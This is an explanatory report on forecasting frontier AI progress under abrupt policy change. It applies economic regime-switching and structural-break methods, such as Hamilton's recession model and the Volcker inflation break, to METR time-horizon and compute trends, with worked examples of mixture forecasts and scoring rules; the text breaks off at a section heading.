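# Forecasting frontier AI when policy can change abruptly

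## Background: what is forecast and how policy can change it

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at some future date, how much computing hardware will exist to run them, and how widely people will use them. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, forecasters usually take several measures that have grown at fairly regular rates for years and extrapolate them. But governments and companies can change the rules on chips, training or release in a day, and extrapolating from past data doesn't predict such changes. Economists have faced the same problem with recessions, inflation and trade wars for decades, and much of the useful methodology comes from them.

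### Inputs, capabilities and deployment

A forecast may concern inputs (chips, electricity, money), capabilities (what a model can do when someone tests it) or deployment (who uses it, and for what). Forecasts of capabilities and deployment can differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey is old by the standards of this field, and differences in wording can shift such answers by ten to 15 years, but wording probably does not explain a 69-year gap. The respondents seem to have treated adoption as a separate and much slower process.

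Policies differ in what they affect first and how quickly other effects follow. Export controls, such as the American ones on chips for China, act on inputs. They can stop a shipment overnight, but chips already installed keep working, so the effect on capabilities builds slowly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware and economics of AI, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the stock starts such a year at 100, it ends at 300, of which 200 is new. A rule that removed 15 percent of the new computing power would leave 270 at the end of the year. If the stock then kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 300 about five weeks late.

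The fifteen percent figure roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate of the share of Nvidia's sales that came from chips designed for the Chinese market while their export was legal. The loss to the world total would be smaller if Nvidia sold the capacity elsewhere. The loss would be proportionally far larger for developers in China, who would bear all of it. A smooth global curve can therefore hide an abrupt change in one country.

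A cap on the size of training runs affects capabilities. It does not change finished models, so outsiders see the effect only some months later, when the next generation arrives late or is weaker than expected. An order to withdraw a model affects deployment, and the model's users notice the same day.

Deployment also feeds back into capabilities, because AI companies use their own models for research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the independent evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, a rule that kept a company's researchers from using their own best model would also slow the capability trend.

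### The trends at the end of 2026

The capability measure that forecasters extrapolate most often is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human needs, not the time the agent spends working. It also does not mean that the agent can do anything a professional does in two hours, because the tasks are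 self-contained and a computer can check the answers, which is untrue of most jobs.

In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a current doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times at the earlier rate. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

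The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are especially uncertain for long tasks, because as of January 2026 METR had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

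The curve is also an unreliable guide to whether progress is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take two. Raising a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

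A measure built without task lengths gives a similar pace. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale and found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). That converts to time horizons doubling every four to five months. They also extended the trend three years ahead, but called the result naive because the method ignores whatever drives the trend, which includes policy.

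How far these gains extend beyond checkable work is disputed. Epoch AI looked for accelerations in capability measures and found them in three, mostly in programming and mathematics. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of them useful, although the newest models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those from the companies' own data. The tasks differ, so the ratios do not refute METR's measurements, but they are a good reason not to forecast deployment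 directly from capability trends.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Other hardware measures have grown faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Additions of hardware therefore grew more slowly after 2023, while time horizons grew faster. A forecaster who expects a chip rule to cut hardware growth by a third cannot assume that capability growth will also fall by a third.

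### Shocks, breaks, switches and scenarios

A policy regime is the set of rules and government practices under which AI is built and used, and which people expect to last. The expectation matters as much as the text of the rules because companies order data centres years ahead, based on the rules they think will apply when the centres open. A rule that is still in force may therefore have little effect on these orders if buyers expect it to end soon.

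Suppose some AI input grows by 20 percent a quarter until a government restricts it in the third quarter and growth drops to 5 percent. The table shows quarterly growth rates under four interpretations of that event, and the level after two years from a start of 100. Without any restriction, the level would be 430.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
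| Passing shock | 20 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 376 |
| Structural break | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 193 |
| Recurring switch | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 288 |
| Scenario: one-year restriction | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 252 |

At the end of the third quarter, every row shows 20, 20, 5. No statistical test on those three numbers can tell the rows apart, but the right forecast for the fourth quarter differs between them. After a passing shock, the forecast is 20 because the old process is intact. After a structural break, which is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, the forecast is 5, and a model fitted to the earlier quarters will keep making errors in the same direction. This break is a location shift, a change in the average level or growth rate.

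With regime switching, the series moves between a few recurring states, and the forecast depends on the transition probability, the chance of moving from one state to another in the next period. Suppose growth is 5 percent in a slow quarter and 20 percent in a fast one, and a slow quarter has a 60 percent chance of leading to another slow one. Expected growth after a slow quarter is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11 percent, which is not the growth rate in either state. Analysts often express the risk of a switch as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 5 percent a quarter gives a 34 percent chance of at least one switch within two years.

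Unlike the other rows, the scenario row gives a path that somebody has specified, here a restriction lasting exactly a year, to work out what would follow. A scenario may or may not come with a probability, and a planner can learn from one that nobody thinks likely.

### Weighting the regimes

A conditional forecast says what will happen if a stated condition holds. An unconditional forecast gives every possible policy its weight. One identity connects them:

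P(outcome) = sum over regimes of P(regime) × P(outcome | regime)

The vertical bar means "given". The regimes must not overlap and must together cover every possibility.

Take the question whether a public model will reach a time horizon of 150 hours by late November 2027. From 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months leads to about 270 hours by then, and doubling every seven months to about 89. Let there be two regimes: either present rules last the year, or some government imposes binding limits on training. Suppose a forecaster gives the limits a 20 percent chance and puts the chance of reaching 150 hours at 70 percent under present rules and 20 percent under limits. These are invented judgements, but the sum is the general one:

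0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

A colleague who agrees about the technology but puts the chance of limits at 40 percent arrives at a forecast of 0.50. This 20-point disagreement about the chance of limits changes the forecast by ten points, because the conditional chances with and without limits are 50 points apart. When those two chances are close together, a disagreement about the politics has little effect on the forecast and is hardly worth arguing about.

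Published AI forecasts often supply only one term of this sum. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Averaging many such forecasts does not supply the missing terms. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a very large review of the field, note that combined forecasts perform well and are most valuable when the errors of the separate methods are not highly correlated. Forecasts that all assume unchanged rules share an error that averaging does not remove.

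### Conditional and causal forecasts

It is tempting to take the 70 and the 20 percent above as the effect of limits on training. They may be nothing of the kind. Governments do not restrict AI at random, and one likely reason for restricting it is that it is advancing fast. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, with these chances:

| Underlying progress | Government restricts | Threshold reached, with restriction | Threshold reached, without |
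|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Slow | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Restriction lowers the chance of reaching the threshold by 20 percentage points in either row, but most restrictions happen when progress is fast. Out of every 100 possible futures, 35 contain a restriction, and progress is fast in 30 of those. The chance of reaching the threshold is therefore 61 percent with a restriction and 48 percent without one. A reader who interpreted these conditional forecasts as causal effects would wrongly conclude that restricting AI makes it more likely to reach the threshold.

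The causal question is what would happen if someone imposed the restriction regardless of how fast progress was. The answer is 40 percent with the restriction and 60 percent without it, and a minister deciding whether to restrict needs these numbers. The 61 and the 48 are also correct, and they are the right numbers for someone who wants to know what a restriction would reveal about the future or who is filling in the mixture identity.

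This complicates the main request that Sarma and colleagues make of forecasters. They observe that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, about how timelines or capabilities would differ under other investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. The request is sound, but forecasters asked only "if the government restricts training, what then?" will give the misleading pair of numbers. A better question also specifies the state of AI just before the decision, or a cause for the policy that has little to do with AI progress, such as a court ruling on procedure.

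Sarma and colleagues also want planners to agree in advance on observable events that would trigger a rethink. One such event is AI completing multi-week software projects on its own. On METR's tasks, simple extrapolation from 27 hours reaches two 40-hour weeks around May 2027, though Naam's comparison suggests that AI would manage real projects of that length later.

Overall, they conclude that the infrastructure of AI forecasting is immature. The field lacks benchmarks that resist saturation and gaming, and it lacks independent checks on influential models. Most important for this report, it lacks resolved forecasts, which are predictions whose outcomes are known. These are needed to test whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

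### Scoring a forecast

Once outcomes are known, forecasters can grade themselves with a proper scoring rule, which gives them the best expected score when they report what they believe. For yes-or-no questions, the common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. The 60 percent forecast above scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, if it comes true and 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60 percent expects a score of 0.24 by reporting it, but 0.33 by exaggerating to 90 percent.

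Many AI forecasts are of a quantity, and these can be scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score beyond yes-or-no questions. For every possible value, the forecast implies a probability that the result will be at or below it. Each of these probabilities has a Brier score, and the CRPS adds up those scores along the scale. The total is in the units of the quantity, and for a single-number forecast with no spread, it equals the distance between the forecast and the result.

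*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) includes a real forecast that we can score with the CRPS. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. We can simplify this to a 30 percent chance of 15 hours, 40 percent of 24 and 30 percent of 40, and suppose the year ends at the 27 hours that METR reported in November. Between 15 and 24 hours, the forecast wrongly gives a 0.3 chance that the horizon is no longer than 15 hours, which adds 0.3² × 9 = 0.81 to the score. Between 24 and 27, it gives a 0.7 chance that the horizon is no longer than 24 hours, which adds 0.7² × 3 = 1.47. Between 27 and 40, it gives a 0.3 chance that the horizon is 40 hours, which adds 0.3² × 13 = 1.17. The CRPS is therefore 3.45 hours. A single estimate of 24 hours would have scored 3, which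 is slightly better. If the horizon had reached 60 hours, the single estimate would have scored 36 and the distribution about 29.

The example is rougher than it looks, because METR's November figure uses a different set of tasks from the one Cotra had in mind. The measured outcome can also be as uncertain as the forecast. By March, Cotra thought the January numbers were much too conservative, largely because a new model's time horizon had been measured at about 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval on that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since horizons grow exponentially, it is usually fairer to score a forecast by how many doublings it was off than by how many hours. Predicting 24 hours when the result is 48 then counts as the same error as predicting 240 when the result is 480.

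## US recessions and models that switch between regimes

The United States had 11 recessions between the Second World War and 2016. Each time, output shrank for a few quarters and then recovered, which makes recessions the standard example of regime switching. The usual model, from Hamilton (1989), *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, lets economists infer from growth figures alone when the economy has changed state.

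Some economists doubt that a recession is a separate state, and linear models treat it as a run of bad shocks to an economy that works the same way throughout. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, argues that technology can make growth faster or slower in good times, but that it is hard to say what a negative technology shock would be. Falling demand and rising unemployment may instead start to reinforce each other once they pass some threshold.

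### The two-state model

In its simplest form, growth in any quarter is the mean for the current state plus random noise. One mean is positive (expansion) and the other negative (recession). Nobody observes the state directly. It follows a Markov chain, which means that the chances for the next quarter depend only on the present state:

| | Expansion next quarter | Recession next quarter |
|---|---|---|
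| Expansion now | p | 1 − p |
| Recession now | 1 − q | q |

The 1989 version also lets deviations from the mean in the previous four quarters affect the present one. Hamilton fitted it to the growth of US gross national product, a measure of output close to GDP, from 1952 to 1984. He chose the parameter values that make the observed growth rates most probable, without using recession dates. The table compares the 1989 estimates, as restated in Boldin's *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach* (1996), with two later sets from Hamilton's 2016 survey. One set comes from fitting the simple version of the model to GDP growth alone. The other comes from the official recession dates set by a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

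| | 1989 model, 1952–84 | GDP alone, 1947–2004 | NBER dates, 1947–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in expansion, % a year | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Growth in recession, % a year | −1.4 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| p, expansion continues | 0.905 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| q, recession continues | 0.755 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Average expansion, quarters | 10.5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Average recession, quarters | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| p + q − 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

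The average durations follow from p and q. An expansion lasts exactly n quarters if it continues n − 1 times and then stops, which has probability pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p). Averaging n over these probabilities gives 1/(1 − p), which is 10.5 quarters when p is 0.905. Half of all expansions would end within about seven quarters, because a few long ones raise the average. This calculation treats an old expansion as no more likely to end than a young one.

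Small differences in p make large differences in duration. Raising p from 0.92 to 0.95 adds nearly two years to the average expansion. Estima, a company that makes statistical software, re-estimated the 1989 model on the original data and reports a standard error of 0.097 on the 0.755 probability that a recession continues into the next quarter. Even with 131 quarters of data, one standard error either way covers average recessions from 2.9 to 6.7 quarters long.

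### One update by hand

The filter is the procedure that revises the probability of each state as data arrive. Take the estimates from GDP alone, where the noise has a standard deviation of 3.34 percentage points, and suppose that an economist is 90 percent sure the economy was expanding last quarter. Before any new figures arrive, the chance of recession this quarter is:

0.10 × 0.74 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.146

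The statistics office then reports that output shrank at an annual rate of 2 percent. That is 1.98 standard deviations below the expansion mean, but only 0.46 below the recession mean. The height of a bell curve z standard deviations from its centre is proportional to exp(−z²/2), which gives 0.140 for expansion and 0.902 for recession. Bayes's rule multiplies each state's prior chance by the height and rescales:

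0.146 × 0.902 / (0.146 × 0.902 + 0.854 × 0.140) = 0.52

One bad quarter has raised the chance of recession from 15 to 52 percent. A second, at −2 percent, would raise it to 83 percent. Growth of +2 percent in the first quarter would have left the chance at 15 percent, because growth at that rate is about equally likely whether or not the economy is in recession.

A second bad quarter also raises the estimated chance that the recession had already begun in the first quarter, from 52 to 79 percent. Economists call this revised figure a smoothed probability. It is better for dating recessions than for warning of them, because it arrives a quarter later.

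### How quickly the current state stops mattering

Let r be the chance that the economy is in recession now. The chance for next quarter is rq + (1 − r)(1 − p), which rearranges to:

(1 − p) + (p + q − 1) × r

In the long run, r settles at (1 − p)/(2 − p − q), or 24 percent with these estimates. Subtracting that value from both sides shows that the gap between r and 24 percent is multiplied by p + q − 1 every quarter. That factor is 0.66 here, so 19 percent of the gap remains after a year. The table compares a forecaster who is certain that the economy is in recession today with one who is certain that it is expanding.

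| Quarters ahead | Chance of recession, if in recession today | If expanding today | Growth forecast, if in recession today | If expanding today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 8% | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 57% | 13% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 38% | 19% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 26% | 23% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

The growth forecasts for a year ahead differ by one percentage point, while the noise alone in the series has a standard deviation of more than three points. Real forecasters are less certain of the current state, so their forecasts would differ by less. A linear model can reproduce most of this gap because it also predicts a gradual return to average growth. Krolzig (2000), in *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*, derives what switching adds to the forecast in a version with one autoregressive term. If ordinary deviations from the mean fade by a factor a each quarter, the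 extra term in a forecast h quarters ahead is proportional to (p + q − 1)ʰ − aʰ. When p + q − 1 equals a, the extra term is zero, and knowing the state doesn't improve the point forecast.

Growth rates converge in this way, but the level of output does not catch up. Hamilton found in 1989 that a typical recession permanently lowers output by about 3 percent. The published estimates imply the same figure. Mean growth differs between the states by 1.52 percentage points a quarter, and the expected difference shrinks to 66 percent of that the next quarter, 44 percent the quarter after, and so on. The differences in all the later quarters add up to 2.95 percent. An AI slowdown may likewise leave capabilities permanently behind their old path, even after growth returns to normal.

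### Changing probabilities and the number of states

Constant transition probabilities are a strong assumption, since an expansion with falling orders and tight credit is presumably more likely to end than one without them. The usual remedy is to make p and q depend on an observed variable through a logistic function, which keeps them between zero and one. For example, if an expansion normally has an 8 percent chance of ending each quarter, the log-odds are −2.44. A warning indicator that adds one to the log-odds raises the chance to 19 percent, and one that adds two raises it to 39 percent. The filter works as before, except that the transition matrix changes each quarter. Filardo and Gordon (1998) used leading indicators in this way in *Business Cycle Durations*, so that the expected length of an expansion or recession could change while it was under way.

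*Markov Switching*, a survey by Song and Woźniak (2020), describes many other variants, including models with no fixed limit on the number of states and models in which the state is related to the shocks that hit the series. Linking the state to the shocks would let a forecast account for AI restrictions that fast progress provokes.

The data can support very little of this flexibility. Hamilton's survey notes that the 11 postwar recessions provide only about 50 quarters of data for estimating everything that happens during a recession. It adds that, according to economic theory, recessions should be difficult or impossible to predict. It therefore recommends keeping transition probabilities constant in most cases and letting only one or two other parameters, such as the mean and the variance, change with the state.

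The number of transition probabilities also grows quickly with the number of states, from two for two states to six for three and 12 for four. Standard tests cannot easily determine how many states there are. If there is only one, the two means in a two-state model are equal, and every value of p and q fits the data equally well. The usual likelihood-ratio test assumes that the data can determine p and q, so its critical values are wrong here. Researchers instead simulate the correct ones or use criteria that penalise extra parameters.

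Boldin showed that the two-state version can be fragile. On revised data for the same years, 1952 to 1984, the estimation had three separate solutions. One closely matched the 1989 estimates, but the other two fitted slightly better, and in those the low state usually lasted a single quarter. Extending the sample by just two years, to 1986, eliminated the solution that matched the 1989 estimates. With data to 1994, one of the remaining solutions put the chance of the low state above 50 percent in only three quarters, in 1958, 1974 and 1980, when output fell by more than 2 percent. That low state no longer matched the usual meaning of a recession. A model with three states (recession, normal expansion and rapid growth) was more stable.

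The 1989 estimates also fit later history poorly. They imply an average cycle of 14.6 quarters, which would mean about five recessions between 1982 and 2000. Estima notes that there was only one, and that it was mild.

### How well the models forecast

Switching models are good at recognising recessions. Hamilton's survey reports the real-time record of an index that uses only GDP. The values for 1967 to 2004 are reconstructed from old editions of the data, while those from 2005 on were published every quarter and never revised. The index tracked the NBER's recession dates very well, but each value came out about four months after the date it described. The survey also cites Chauvet and Piger (2008), who had success in real time with monthly data on sales, income, employment and industrial production.

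Forecasts of growth have done much worse. In *A Comparison of the Forecast Performance of Markov-Switching and Threshold Autoregressive Models*, Clements and Krolzig (1998) compared the 1989 type of model with one in which the state depends on past growth, using both real data on American output and simulations. Neither model consistently beat the other or a linear one, which they attributed to the instability of models with only two states.

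Krolzig's 2000 paper describes a similar test. He estimated the models once, on data up to 1984, and then forecast growth one to eight quarters ahead from successive dates between 1985 and 1996. This produced 46 forecasts at one quarter ahead and 39 at eight. The linear model did best overall, by a small margin.

To remove the effect of any possible change in the economy after 1984, Krolzig generated 1,000 artificial histories from the 1989 model, which ensured that switching was present. One quarter ahead, the forecast errors had a standard deviation of 0.98 percentage points with the true parameters, 1.01 with an estimated switching model and 1.03 with a linear one. At 12 quarters, the standard deviation was 1.07 for both estimated models. So even when the switching model is correct, it can improve forecasts only slightly over a linear one.

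*Why Do Regime-Switching Models Forecast So Badly?* (Dacco and Satchell, 1999) proves for a simple switching model that a forecaster who knows the true model can still do worse than a random walk, which predicts no change or a constant drift, if they mispredict the future regime even a small fraction of the time. The paper uses the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar as its example.

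The GDP estimates above show how this can happen. If a forecaster picks one state and predicts its mean growth, a wrong pick adds 5.1 percentage points of error, the distance between the two means. Always predicting average growth gives the same mean squared error as picking the wrong state 18 percent of the time. A forecaster who knows today's state for certain and assumes it will continue is wrong 12 percent of the time one quarter ahead and 20 percent of the time two quarters ahead, so by the second quarter they do worse than if they had predicted the average. Weighting the means by their probabilities avoids the added error from wrong picks, but the resulting forecast is close to a linear one.

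Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, checked this for a wider range of models. They simulated 2,000 series of 200 observations each, all of which switched between regimes, with parameters close to those of the 1989 model. At best, the switching model's average absolute forecast error was 12 percent smaller than the linear model's. For forecasts more than two quarters ahead, the gain was generally not statistically significant.

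They also divided the error by cause. Mistakes about future states accounted for about 60 percent on average, and errors in the estimated parameters for 10 to 15 percent. Uncertainty about the present state contributed almost nothing, and most of the rest was noise that no model could predict. Better filters would therefore help little, and more accurate forecasts would require better predictions of the switches.

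### Where switching models do better

Some of the poor record may come from the years that researchers chose for their tests. Pick (2015), in *Forecasting with Markov Switching Models*, argues that most of the evaluation periods fell in the Great Moderation, the unusually calm decades after the mid-1980s. In a symmetric model with three states, a linear forecast is the best available whenever the economy is in the middle state, so a switching model has little chance of beating a linear one in a test that consists mainly of such quarters. Nevertheless, Boot and Pick, in a working paper for the Dutch central bank, list disappointing results for exchange rates as well as US output.

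Krolzig studied the opposite situation, the recession of 1990–91. A three-state model, estimated on data up to the middle of 1990 and then updated each quarter, forecast the path of output much better than a linear model did. A version that included employment also consistently outperformed its linear equivalent. These results support the theory, which predicts the largest gain when the economy is in its less common state. But Krolzig chose the episode for that reason, and forecasts from several dates within one recession amount to little more than one test.

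Ang and Bekaert (2001) studied American, German and British interest rates and found that regime-switching models forecast better than single-regime models on data not used for estimation.

The case for switching models is stronger when the forecast is a whole probability distribution. Krolzig shows that a switching model's forecast distribution is a mixture of bell curves, one for each state, weighted by the chance of being in that state. Unlike the forecast distribution from an ordinary linear model, this mixture can be lopsided, and its spread can change from quarter to quarter. Dacco and Satchell suggest that mean squared error is the wrong way to judge switching models, since it scores only the central forecast.

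The mixture distribution helps more when the states are further apart. After the first bad quarter in the worked example, the mixture gives a 10.2 percent chance that output will shrink next quarter at an annual rate of more than 3 percent. A single bell curve with the same mean and variance gives a close figure, 9.6 percent, because the two states' means are only one and a half standard deviations apart and their bell curves largely overlap.

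The two states of the invented AI input in the previous section, with growth of 5 and 20 percent a quarter, are much further apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of three points, growth after a slow quarter will land within two points of the 11 percent forecast only about 6 percent of the time. The average is still the best forecast by squared error, but a company that built power stations for 11 percent growth would nearly always end up with too much or too little capacity.

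### Recessions that professional forecasters missed

Human forecasters can use information that two-state models lack, such as a bank failure or a speech by a finance minister, but they have still predicted recessions poorly. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined GDP forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Of 153 recessions, the consensus of private-sector economists had predicted only five by April of the preceding year. Forecasters lowered their estimates as a recession approached, but too slowly, and they underestimated its size until the year of the recession was almost over. Official forecasts were practically the same as private ones.

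Forecasters would miss some recessions even with good judgement. In the table above, even a forecaster who is certain that the economy is in recession expects growth of 0.8 percent next quarter, because the recession may end. Starting from an expansion, the chance of being in recession in any given later quarter never rises above 24 percent. Somebody who used this model perfectly but published only the expected growth rate would therefore miss every recession. A fair test would check whether forecasters gave recessions a sensible probability, which can't be worked out from a single growth figure. The slow revisions are harder to excuse, since the filter's probability of recession rises from 15 to 83 percent in two quarters.

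The same applies to AI forecasters who publish a single date or growth rate. Their central forecast may never include a halt in training, even if they think a halt is quite possible.

### From recessions to AI policy

Unlike the state of the business cycle, the state of AI policy is mostly visible. A government publishes an export rule on a known date, so a forecaster doesn't need a filter to detect it. Enforcement, and how long companies expect the rule to last, are harder to see. But Bessec and Bouabdallah found that uncertainty about the present state hardly matters for forecasting, and a forecaster who has read every current rule still has to predict the next one.

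Policy regimes may also last longer than recessions. If each of two regimes had a 95 percent chance of continuing through the quarter, the factor p + q − 1 would be 0.90, and 66 percent of the information in today's regime would remain after a year, compared with 19 percent for the business cycle. In that case, a one-year AI forecast should depend heavily on the rules now in force. But nobody has enough data to tell whether the quarterly chance is 95 percent or 85 percent.

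The relative error in the estimated rate of an event that has happened k times is about 1/√k. The estimated chance that a US recession ends in a given quarter is about 25 percent, with a standard error of around 10 points, which is a relative error of 40 percent after several observed recoveries. With two observed exits from an AI policy regime, the relative error would be about 70 percent, before allowing for the possibility that the rate changes with elections, accidents or the speed of AI progress. Including those factors is sensible in principle, but each would add a parameter, and two exits are barely enough to estimate one. The later section on combining the pieces therefore sets hazard rates for AI partly by judgement.

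More fundamentally, the two-state model can only switch between states it already includes. For recessions this is tolerable but not entirely safe. The 1990 recession resembled earlier ones in many ways, but in Krolzig's model of output and employment, the state of rapid growth after a recession never appears after 1985. For AI, the next regime may be a licensing system, a cap on computing power or a treaty, and a matrix fitted to past export rules assigns each of these a probability of zero.

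Hamilton's survey describes a partial answer from economists. In a change-point model, the process leaves each regime for good and enters a new one with new parameters. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) extended the idea to forecasting by assuming that the size and duration of past and future breaks come from a common distribution. A new regime then has to fall within the same general range as the old ones, but it need not resemble any particular one. When there have been many breaks, the data help determine that range. AI policy has had only a few so far, so the width of the range would come almost entirely from the forecaster's starting assumptions.

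## US inflation and forecasts that fail after a structural break

In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed how it fought inflation. Under its new chair, Paul Volcker, it limited the growth of the money supply and let short-term interest rates rise to around 20 percent. Consumer prices, which were rising by more than 14 percent a year in early 1980, rose by less than 4 percent in 1982, and inflation stayed low for most of the next four decades. Economists usually treat the end of high inflation as a structural break rather than a switch between recurring states, such as recession and expansion, because high inflation did not return in any regular pattern.

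*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) compares US inflation with forecasts made two quarters ahead by the Fed and by the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Both sets of forecasts were too low between 1970 and 1980, when oil prices repeatedly pushed inflation up, and then too high for two decades. Forecasters knew about Volcker's policy, which was public, but they may have doubted that it would last. Averaging the errors over the whole period would hide much of the problem, because the early and late errors partly cancel, so Rossi recommends measuring accuracy over shorter stretches.

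Output also became steadier in the mid-1980s. Stock (2004), in *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle*, reports that the standard deviation of annual GDP growth fell from 2.6 percent in the 1980s to 1.5 percent between 1990 and 2001. In simulations with four economic models, the Fed's new policy, an obvious explanation, accounted for at most 26 percent of the fall in volatility, and in one model it slightly increased volatility. Stock warns that if the fall was mostly luck, forecasters should expect higher volatility to return.

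It returned for inflation in 2021. The previous December, the median projection of the Fed's policymakers was that consumer prices would rise 1.8 percent during the year. They rose about 5.5 percent. The median projection for 2022 was 2.6 percent, and the outcome was about 5.7. For 2023 the policymakers projected 3.1 percent, and inflation came in slightly lower, at about 2.8. (These figures use the price index for personal consumption, from fourth quarter to fourth quarter. Later revisions moved the outcomes by a few tenths of a point.)

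### Finding a break

The Chow test is the standard way to check whether a series changed at a known date. Economists fit a model to the whole sample, then fit it separately to the data before and after that date. If the separate fits reduce the squared errors by more than chance would explain, they reject the hypothesis of no break. For a single coefficient, this amounts to dividing the estimated change by its standard error and checking whether the ratio is above 1.96 or below -1.96.

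That threshold is valid only if the economist chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who tries every date and keeps the strongest result will find breaks in stable series. Andrews worked out the correct thresholds for this kind of search in 1993. According to Stock, the threshold for one coefficient is 2.95 if the search covers the central 70 percent of the sample.

In 1998, Bai and Perron extended the search to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimise the squared errors, and further tests indicate whether another break is worth adding. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a review of such methods, notes that letting only some coefficients change can make the estimates more precise and the tests more powerful.

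Stock describes searches for a single break in US data from 1959 to 2002. The searches dated the break in inflation to the second quarter of 1973 and the break in the three-month Treasury bill rate to the first quarter of 1981, and found no break in GDP growth. A method that allows only one break can't date both the rise of inflation in the 1970s and its fall in the 1980s.

All these methods look back over a completed sample, but a forecaster needs to know about a break that has just happened. A search of the central 70 percent of Stock's 44 years leaves out the last six and a half, because a few observations after a break are not enough to estimate the new behaviour. The table gives the chance of detecting a shift in a series' average equal to one standard deviation of its quarterly noise. It assumes that the earlier average is known from a long record, and it applies the two thresholds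 at the true date of the break.

| Quarters of data since the break | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a known date (1.96) | 17% | 29% | 52% | 81% | 93% |
| Threshold for an unknown date (2.95) | 3% | 6% | 17% | 45% | 70% |

The forecaster has an even chance of detecting the shift after a year if its date is known, but only after more than two years if it isn't. Policy forecasters have an advantage because they usually know when a rule took effect. But they must commit to the date before they see the data, and the test loses power if companies stockpile beforehand or if the rule takes months to have an effect.

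### Why shifts in the average do the most damage

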